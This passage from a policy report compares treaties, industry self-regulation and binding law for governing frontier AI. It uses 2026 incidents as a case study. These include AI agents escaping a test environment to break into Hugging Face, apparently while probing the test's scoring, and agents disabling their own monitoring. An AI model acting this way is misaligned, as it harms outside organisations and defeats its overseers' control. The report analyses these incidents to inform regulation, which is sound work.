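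Selection also does not rule out an effect from the treaty itself. According to PoliSciData's *New View on Treaty Effects*, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins argued in 2005 that treaties can attract states willing to comply and still constrain them afterwards.

### Ozone and biological weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 are binding treaties that nearly every state has joined. The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans.

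| | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Reduce and later end the production and use of listed chemicals | Never develop, make or stockpile biological weapons |
| Cost of staying out | Members stop trading in the chemicals with non-members | None in the treaty |
| Help with compliance | A fund pays poorer countries' extra costs | No fund |
| How others discover a breach | National reports and measurements of the air | Intelligence, defectors and accidents |
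| Response to a breach | Financial help, warnings or loss of treaty privileges, including trade | A complaint to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto |

The ozone treaty at first required members only to halve CFC use over about a decade. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The treaty's trade restrictions gave other countries a reason to join, since countries outside it would lose suppliers and customers. In 1990 members created the fund, which brought in poorer countries that had not caused most of the damage. As substitutes became available, governments tightened the requirement, and industrialised countries agreed to end CFC production by 1996.

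Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss that deadline. Other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, foreign donors helped pay for closing its factories, and production ended in 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

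Downs and colleagues nevertheless classed the protocol as shallow. They noted that most of the reductions came before ratification and cited research suggesting that polluters were already prepared to make them. But E&E News' *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate* describes a 2007 study which found that CFC use would have grown sharply without the treaty, and that by 2010 the chemicals' warming effect would have equalled nearly half that of carbon dioxide emissions. That projection assumes that CFC use would have kept growing, which the sceptics dispute. Their criticism fits the first cuts better than the later ones, when the treaty required a complete phase-out and covered many countries that had planned no reductions of their own.

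The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons outright but does not provide for inspections. The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969, so joining required little change. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed any Security Council action on a complaint. Other governments learned the scale of the program only after scientists defected, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

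The ban was as strict as a legal duty can be, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from running one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. It still had some influence, since the Soviet government felt it had to hide the program and no state now openly claims a right to such weapons.

Inspections would not easily have fixed this, because the same equipment can produce vaccines and weapons, and a small laboratory can hold dangerous organisms. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The motives for cheating also differed between the two treaties. CFC smugglers did it for money, while the Soviet Union sought a military advantage over its main rival. An AI treaty would have to deal with both motives.

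### The chemical industry's promises

Companies face weaker temptations than superpowers, and researchers can compare thousands of companies. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In October 1989 the main American trade association responded by requiring its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and reported its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but it had never expelled one for failing to meet them.

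*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using government data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated how much each facility would normally emit for its size and type of business. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

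Responsible Care members improved more slowly than the rest of the industry. After 1990 other companies began improving faster, while members continued at about the same pace. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but few companies joined or left, so this method could detect little. The cautious conclusion is that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster, and the evidence is too weak to conclude that it made them worse.

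Dirtier companies were also more likely to belong. They may have wanted technical help, but membership also let them look like careful companies, which King and Lenox call a smoke screen. The association was trying to protect the industry's reputation, which it could do by changing public opinion as well as by reducing pollution.

Members of Responsible Care may have reported their early emissions more fully than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier in King and Lenox's study. The study also measured routine pollution, although the programme was partly a response to the catastrophic accident at Bhopal. Such accidents are too rare for King and Lenox to have judged whether the programme made another one less likely. Research on AI pledges would face the same difficulty.

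By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Outside audits under ISO 14001

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a better record. It requires a company to review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems. Like Responsible Care, it lets the company set its own pollution targets. But a facility needs an outside audit to be certified. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000.

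*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined about 3,700 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to test whether certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation of government rules. Careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, so the study accounted for each facility's earlier record and the factors that influenced its decision to join. It concluded that certified facilities complied better than they would have without joining. A later book by Prakash and Potoski reports that members also pollute less on average.

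They suggest this is because audits discourage deliberate violations and the management system helps companies find violations they did not know about, but they have no direct evidence for either explanation. The contrast with Responsible Care suggests that outside audits matter, but it does not prove it, because one study measured emissions and the other measured compliance with the law.

ISO 14001 also depended on that law. The standard set no emissions limits, and certified companies became better at meeting the government's limits. The voluntary system helped fill a gap in enforcement, since officials inspected fewer than 1% of 122,226 large facilities for all three kinds of pollution between 1996 and 1998. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, uses a similar approach, but a certified AI developer has few precise legal limits to obey, so an audit has less to check it against.

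### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to examine each plant. It grades the plants and keeps its reports confidential. As GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) explains, INPO has no legal authority over its members, and the industry did not create it to replace the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

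INPO's staff can also take a bad report to a company's chief executive and then to its board, and INPO's pressure can lead to a shutdown, according to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS. Some members resisted INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. King and Lenox report that INPO twice disclosed its findings to the NRC, which inspected the plants itself and ordered one shutdown. A company that ignored its peers therefore risked an inspection by the NRC, which could close its plant.

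Insurance adds to the pressure on operators. James Ellis, who led INPO, lists insurance rates among the reasons it works. The shared pool under the Price-Anderson Act also gives each operator a financial interest in the others' safety. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC who gives INPO much more credit, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

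The evidence doesn't show how much credit self-regulation and government regulation each deserve for the safety record of American nuclear power. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes a surprising success for self-regulation, and American reactors have had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. But every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so researchers have no non-members to compare. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

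After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted the institute in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). INPO's authority may also depend on a settled industry. Several nuclear start-ups have balked at joining, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*.

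### What carries over to AI

Only a few companies build frontier AI models, which is an advantage the chemical industry lacked. In a small group, each member can watch the others, and a large company may gain enough from a safer industry to pay for improvements itself. Frontier developers also share a reputation, since a disaster caused by one would probably bring stricter rules for all. The review by Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to have larger effects, which favours talks among the few countries that host leading developers.

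But AI developers compete much harder than nuclear utilities. Regulation limited competition among the utilities, so they could share safety methods without losing customers to one another. AI companies guard their methods, and antitrust law makes them cautious about joint action. They also have no shared insurance pool.

Races also make punishment a weaker deterrent. In the tariff model, a party that cheats suffers because it will need its partners later. Suppose instead that each period brings a 50% chance that one developer wins the race for good and no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The factor δ then falls from 0.95 to about 0.48, and even permanent punishment deters cheating only if the gain is less than about 0.9 times L, down from 19 times L. A developer that expects to win soon has little reason to fear a fine or a boycott next year. A check before training or release is then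 more useful than a larger penalty afterwards.

Breaches are also harder to detect in AI. Scientists could measure CFC-11 in the air, and King and Lenox had ten years of public emissions data, though they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No public register records what a developer's unreleased models did in testing. The tanker example suggests making rules about things inspectors can see, such as whether a data centre has the required security equipment or an auditor has signed a report. But such precautions are useful only if they reduce the danger, and AI researchers have less evidence of this than shipping regulators had for separate ballast tanks.

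The speed of AI development also makes it harder to learn what works. King and Lenox could follow Responsible Care for six years after it began. AI developers may release several generations of models in that time, so a study could show that a safeguard worked only on systems that are no longer in use.

There is also no record of AI causing a catastrophe. If the risk of one were 2% a year, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 82%. If safety rules cut the risk to 0.2% a year, that chance would be 98%. Regulators would therefore learn very little from such a decade about whether the rules had worked. They can learn more from smaller failures that share a cause with larger ones, as long as companies report them.

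### Legal status and enforcement

The evidence does little to support the idea that legal status alone changes behaviour. The Soviet Union broke a binding ban for years, while nuclear operators obeyed an institute that had no legal power over them. The consequences of a breach explain more of the difference in compliance, although none of the studies isolates their effect.

The evidence on checking compliance is more mixed. Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from oversight or transparency in treaties, while companies with outside audits did better under ISO 14001. A likely explanation is that checking works when someone will act on the results. A certified factory could lose its certificate, and a regulator could punish its violations, whereas a government that reports poor results to a treaty committee usually loses nothing. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of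 Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly finds that effective industry programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

Law still matters because governments control the strongest sanctions. A port can detain a ship and a regulator can shut a reactor because the law allows it. For AI, this makes the European Commission's power to withdraw a model more important than the fact that the EU's rules are binding. Full compliance with SB 53 would be weak evidence that the act had reduced risk, because developers write the frameworks they must obey. A voluntary audit could have some of the same force if a bad report led an insurer to cancel a developer's cover or a cloud company to cut off the developer's computing power, but the White House Accord's four steps require neither response.

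## Can rules cover hazards nobody foresaw? The AI agent break-ins of 2026

Penalties cannot influence conduct that the rules do not cover. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Companies, prosecutors, outside testers and legislators all had to respond, so we can compare how the four approaches handle a danger that existing rules did not cover.

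### Precise rules and broad principles

A legislature can set rules that tell developers exactly what to do, or principles that state a goal and let developers work out how to reach it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a principle that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure". A rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol.

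Rules are easier to enforce, because developers know what they must do and inspectors can show when they haven't done it. But rules go out of date quickly and encourage companies to follow the wording while neglecting the purpose. For example, a developer could fully obey a law requiring tests for help with biological weapons, then release a model that is dangerous because it can hack. A law requiring "adequate testing" would cover both dangers, but the developer would judge for itself whether its hacking tests were adequate, and an official who disagreed would have to argue the point case by case.

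Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, though some duties could be precise from the beginning. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how each developer applies the principles, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. As safety practices mature, regulators would probably turn more of the principles into rules. Duties can differ in how much detail they need, so a law could define reportable incidents exactly while leaving the design of safeguards open.

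This proposal assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that developers are best placed to improve safety practices but lack the right incentives. It also assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

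The assumption about regulators is the hardest to meet. Regulators need skilled staff and access to models and records to judge a developer's safeguards. A regulator without these has to rely on the company's own account, and principles then differ little from self-regulation. SB 53 has this weakness because it lets developers design their own safeguards but gives officials no new right to inspect them.

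### What happened

The Hugging Face attack began during a test of AI models' hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards because it believed the test environment was isolated, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) explains. The agents reached the internet and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests.

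Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Meta has also found that its AI gained access to outside systems without permission. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Legislators had foreseen the general danger behind these incidents. SB 53 already required large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use, but it did not require them to report this form of it. A law that misses one form of a danger legislators foresaw would probably do worse against a danger nobody had imagined.

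### The gap in SB 53

SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", which the text in AGORA defines as one of four events:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

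Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-ins, and no report suggests that they did the billion dollars of damage that the act associates with a catastrophe. Deception was therefore the only remaining ground on which the act might have required a report. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exception for tests might not have applied. But the act also required that the agents deceive OpenAI itself, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The act did not cover the other break-ins either.

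Legislators chose to leave this gap, so it reflects the compromises needed to pass the law as much as the limits of foresight. When promoting his bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office had listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report. Amendments in September 2025 then limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill had also lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The committee describes these changes as responses to opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

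Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the act's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature can change that definition at any time, but the review would not prompt it to.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

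Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, instead of vetoing it in September 2024. It would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut down their models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It would also have clarified their legal liability.

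An April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required developers to report every AI safety incident to a new state body. In the version that Newsom vetoed, a model acting without a user's request counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under that definition, though it could have disputed whether the attack had raised that risk.

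The bill's other provisions might have made less difference. Its liability rules applied only to mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Stein and Harris, 2025, *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*). Outside auditors might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but an amendment described in the same committee's *SB 1047* would have delayed audits until 2028. A shutdown switch helps only if someone knows there is a reason to use it, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

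TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* reports that critics feared SB 1047 would stifle innovation and crush developers of open-source AI. The break-ins do not answer that objection, which is about the bill's drawbacks. They are more of a problem for Newsom's statement in his veto letter that state regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Much of the evidence about a new hazard comes from small incidents, and the state cannot rely on hearing about these unless the law requires companies to report them.

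### What prosecutors did with older laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September, issued a subpoena at the end of the month and sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. He could do this without SB 53 by using older laws, which work like principles because a judge decides whether a company's conduct was unfair or endangered the public.

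The investigation also produced information that OpenAI had not published. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators that more than 80 had occurred. IBTimes UK cautions that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the state's claims. Huo reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

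Bonta also had authority over OpenAI under a binding agreement, though it did not prevent the break-in. He signed it when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, and it required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico.

Other states had fewer legal tools. Pennsylvania joined a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). A bipartisan group of attorneys general also urged Congress to regulate large AI models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

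Broad laws give companies little guidance in advance. For example, OpenAI could not have looked up how isolated a hacking test must be under public nuisance law. If California wins, the court could make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments, as Bonk explains. The judge would then be setting specific requirements that the law lacks, but they would apply only to OpenAI.

### Disclosures and pauses

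OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face revealed the intrusion. The public waited longer to learn of incidents that no victim had made public first. The German incident took place in May but didn't become known until Reuters reported it in September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. These delays don't prove that either company concealed anything, because a developer may not notice what its agents have done until it searches old records.

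On 18 August OpenAI said it had strengthened containment, widened monitoring and slowed some training while it checked its safeguards, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September another agent escaped, this time during training, and contacted an outside chatbot. California says in its complaint that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours because nothing stopped it automatically.

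OpenAI then announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

No state official could have ordered these steps under SB 53, so they are good evidence that companies can restrain themselves at real cost. They are weaker evidence that companies would do so without any legal pressure, because by late September OpenAI was under investigation in its home state and Newsom had ordered his agencies to recommend stricter laws.

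### What outside investigators found

On 26 August METR published a brief independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, while Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test.

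This disagreement affects what a rule should require. If the agents were looking for solutions, keeping the solutions out of reach might prevent another break-in. If they were studying the scoring, developers might need to design their tests differently. A regulator that had written a detailed rule in August could easily have addressed the wrong cause.

METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the agents' messages and reasoning, since American law gave it no right of access. An investigation also depends on the records a company keeps, and a right of access would not have recovered information that OpenAI never collected. Huo reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

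### No agreed standard for containment

No widely used AI standard appears to specify how to isolate a model under test. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST's framework defines how strong the isolation must be or who should try to break it before a test begins. General computer-security standards cover isolated networks, but developers had no agreed way to decide how much isolation is enough for a model good at hacking.

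On 20 September OpenAI noticed the escape quickly, but the run continued anyway, so a standard that required only monitoring would have achieved little. Developers also need a way to stop runs automatically. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Agents must therefore be unable to interfere with the systems that monitor them, and someone independent should check this.

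Bonta's complaint may eventually help standards writers by making more of these failures public. Until then, a few developers have most of the experience needed to write a good standard, and they have little reason to publish embarrassing details.

### How California proposes to close the gap

OpenAI was among the first to propose a fix. On 22 August it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for "potential serious incidents" during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

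The definition fits the Hugging Face attack closely, but it may be too narrow. It might not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's network without reading any records. The table compares how different wordings would treat several incidents. The answers are interpretations, except for the state's view of the Hugging Face attack.

| Incident | Reportable under SB 53 | "Serious incident" in OpenAI's proposal | Any loss of control |
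|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agents suppress monitoring alerts inside OpenAI | Possibly, as deception | No | Yes |
| An agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent shuts down a hospital network but hurts nobody (hypothetical) | Not unless the damage is enormous | Probably not | Yes |

Newsom's order of 18 September asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". A duty that broad would produce many reports. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, California's Office of Emergency Services would receive more than one a day, and its staff would have to decide which mattered. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* includes such sorting among the choices California faces in carrying out SB 53.

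The agencies' report, which Newsom released on 18 November, recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would have made little difference in July, because the current deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI went public the day after it identified its agents as the likely attackers. OpenAI took longer to notice the incident than to disclose it, so requiring developers to monitor their agents would probably help more than shortening the deadline.

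The report also proposes that the state set baseline safety standards for developers. Licensed auditors would turn these into testing procedures, examine models throughout development and give regulators their full findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). This resembles what Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024, and it would add the supervision that SB 53 lacks. The auditors would have to be independent enough to report unfavorable findings. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, and the report suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies.

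State officials would gain the power to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it when the danger passed. Because this power would not depend on a list of forbidden behaviours, it could cover a hazard nobody had foreseen. But officials would still have to learn of the danger in time, which they could not have done in July.

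California could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This would be an attempt to regulate a hazard before it causes an incident. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give regulators some evidence before they set a limit.

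None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts, and members could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiener has won a seat in Congress and plans to propose AI safety legislation there.

### Speed and durability

The table measures each response from 13 July, the last day of the activity that Hugging Face recorded.

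| Response | Days later | What it depends on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discloses its role | 8 | OpenAI's willingness to disclose other incidents |
| OpenAI announces slower training | 36 | OpenAI's own decision |
| METR publishes its findings | 44 | A developer's cooperation with each new investigation |
| California announces an investigation | About 55 | The Attorney General |
| Newsom orders recommendations | 67 | The governor and his successor |
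| California sues OpenAI | 126 | A court ruling |
| Newsom releases the recommendations | 128 | New legislation |
| Legislators can introduce a bill | 147 | If it passes, it lasts until repeal or federal preemption |

Standards would be slower still. If an ISO committee had begun work on containment in July 2026, it would normally finish in about mid-2029.

On 4 September, three legislators who wrote American frontier AI laws, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois acts, asked developers to negotiate a common safety framework with outside verification, KTVU reported. They wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action". They wanted the framework in addition to new laws.

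The companies could drop their measures as quickly as they had adopted them. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing the slowdown, and another agent escaped about three weeks later. Restarting may have been reasonable on the evidence OpenAI had, but the company didn't need outside approval. A statute would still apply after the public lost interest and OpenAI came under pressure to sell a new product.

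Law can respond faster if legislators let officials set the details. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the act covered, but amendments replaced this power with annual recommendations to the legislature. With a similar power over the definition of an incident, officials could have used an emergency procedure to close the reporting gap within weeks. They could also have narrowed the definition under pressure from industry, so the legislature would need to set a minimum that officials could not lower.

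## Can binding rules be adopted, and do softer measures help or delay them?

Officials can close a gap in the rules within weeks only if a legislature has already given them the power. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed none. Many people therefore favour softer measures, which companies and agencies can adopt at once. Critics fear that these measures reduce the pressure on legislators and delay binding law.

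### Experts' doubts about binding rules

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study conducted for RAND, an American research organisation, in three rounds in January and February 2025. In it, 24 US experts in AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of measure that might make a catastrophe less likely.

The experts were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and they grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They found voluntary safety standards and incentives for developers to find and disclose risks the most promising. They found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising.

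The panel also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on promising measures that do not need federal action. They also recommend well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from lawsuits or prosecution when they look for a model's flaws in good faith.

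The panel's views on feasibility do not show whether a measure would work. A law requiring audits could be almost impossible to pass and still greatly reduce risk once in force. Peter Slattery, who worked on the larger Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, told MIT Sloan that laws and treaties may become necessary. Both studies could be right, because a law can be necessary and still unlikely to pass.

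The RAND panel finished seven months before California enacted SB 53 and 17 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Illinois has since made audits compulsory, although the panel had rated mandatory audits among the least promising measures. The forecast about Congress has so far been more accurate. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a debate on 1 December 2026 at which a Republican state legislator, the head of a technology trade group and the head of a privacy group disagreed about state laws, but none expected a comprehensive federal law soon.

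### Why Congress is slow

Lack of public support is not the main obstacle to binding rules. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (reported in Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Those bills cover subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI, so the totals are weak evidence of action on catastrophic risk.

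A broad bill in Congress has to pass through many committees. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills from the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

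The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Franklin introduced on 23 July. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 53. They would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work. Requirements would vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

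The June draft was stricter than California's SB 53 in some ways. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, so a 100-day violation could have cost $100 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The draft would also have given CAISI, the American testing institute, a basis in law and $300 million over three years. But the audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

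### Overriding state law

The main dispute over these bills is about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

The White House then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor an agency has the power to cancel state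 laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Federal opposition can discourage state legislators even if Butler is right. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. In May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

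The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though not how people use them. In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, was narrower but would still have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would probably have kept California from extending SB 53 to cover more losses of control.

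The industry's argument for preemption is that companies cannot easily follow different rules in 50 states. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at the December debate that inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence against the few that apply only to frontier developers.

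Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objects to stopping the states from acting in the meantime, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His argument is strong if the federal law is weak or hard to amend. It would be weaker if Congress let an agency update the rules, because the agency could then respond as quickly as a state.

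On 19 November Trahan proposed making the FRONTIER Act a floor that would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

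A federal floor would be hard to apply to laws that protect people in different ways. If the federal law required two confidential audits a year and a state required one audit with a published summary, a court might have to decide which was more protective. A floor would also leave companies with different rules in different states, which the industry wants to avoid. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has drafted a bill that would override state laws only where they conflict with it, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains.

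Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a stricter bill more likely to pass, but President Trump could veto it, and his administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

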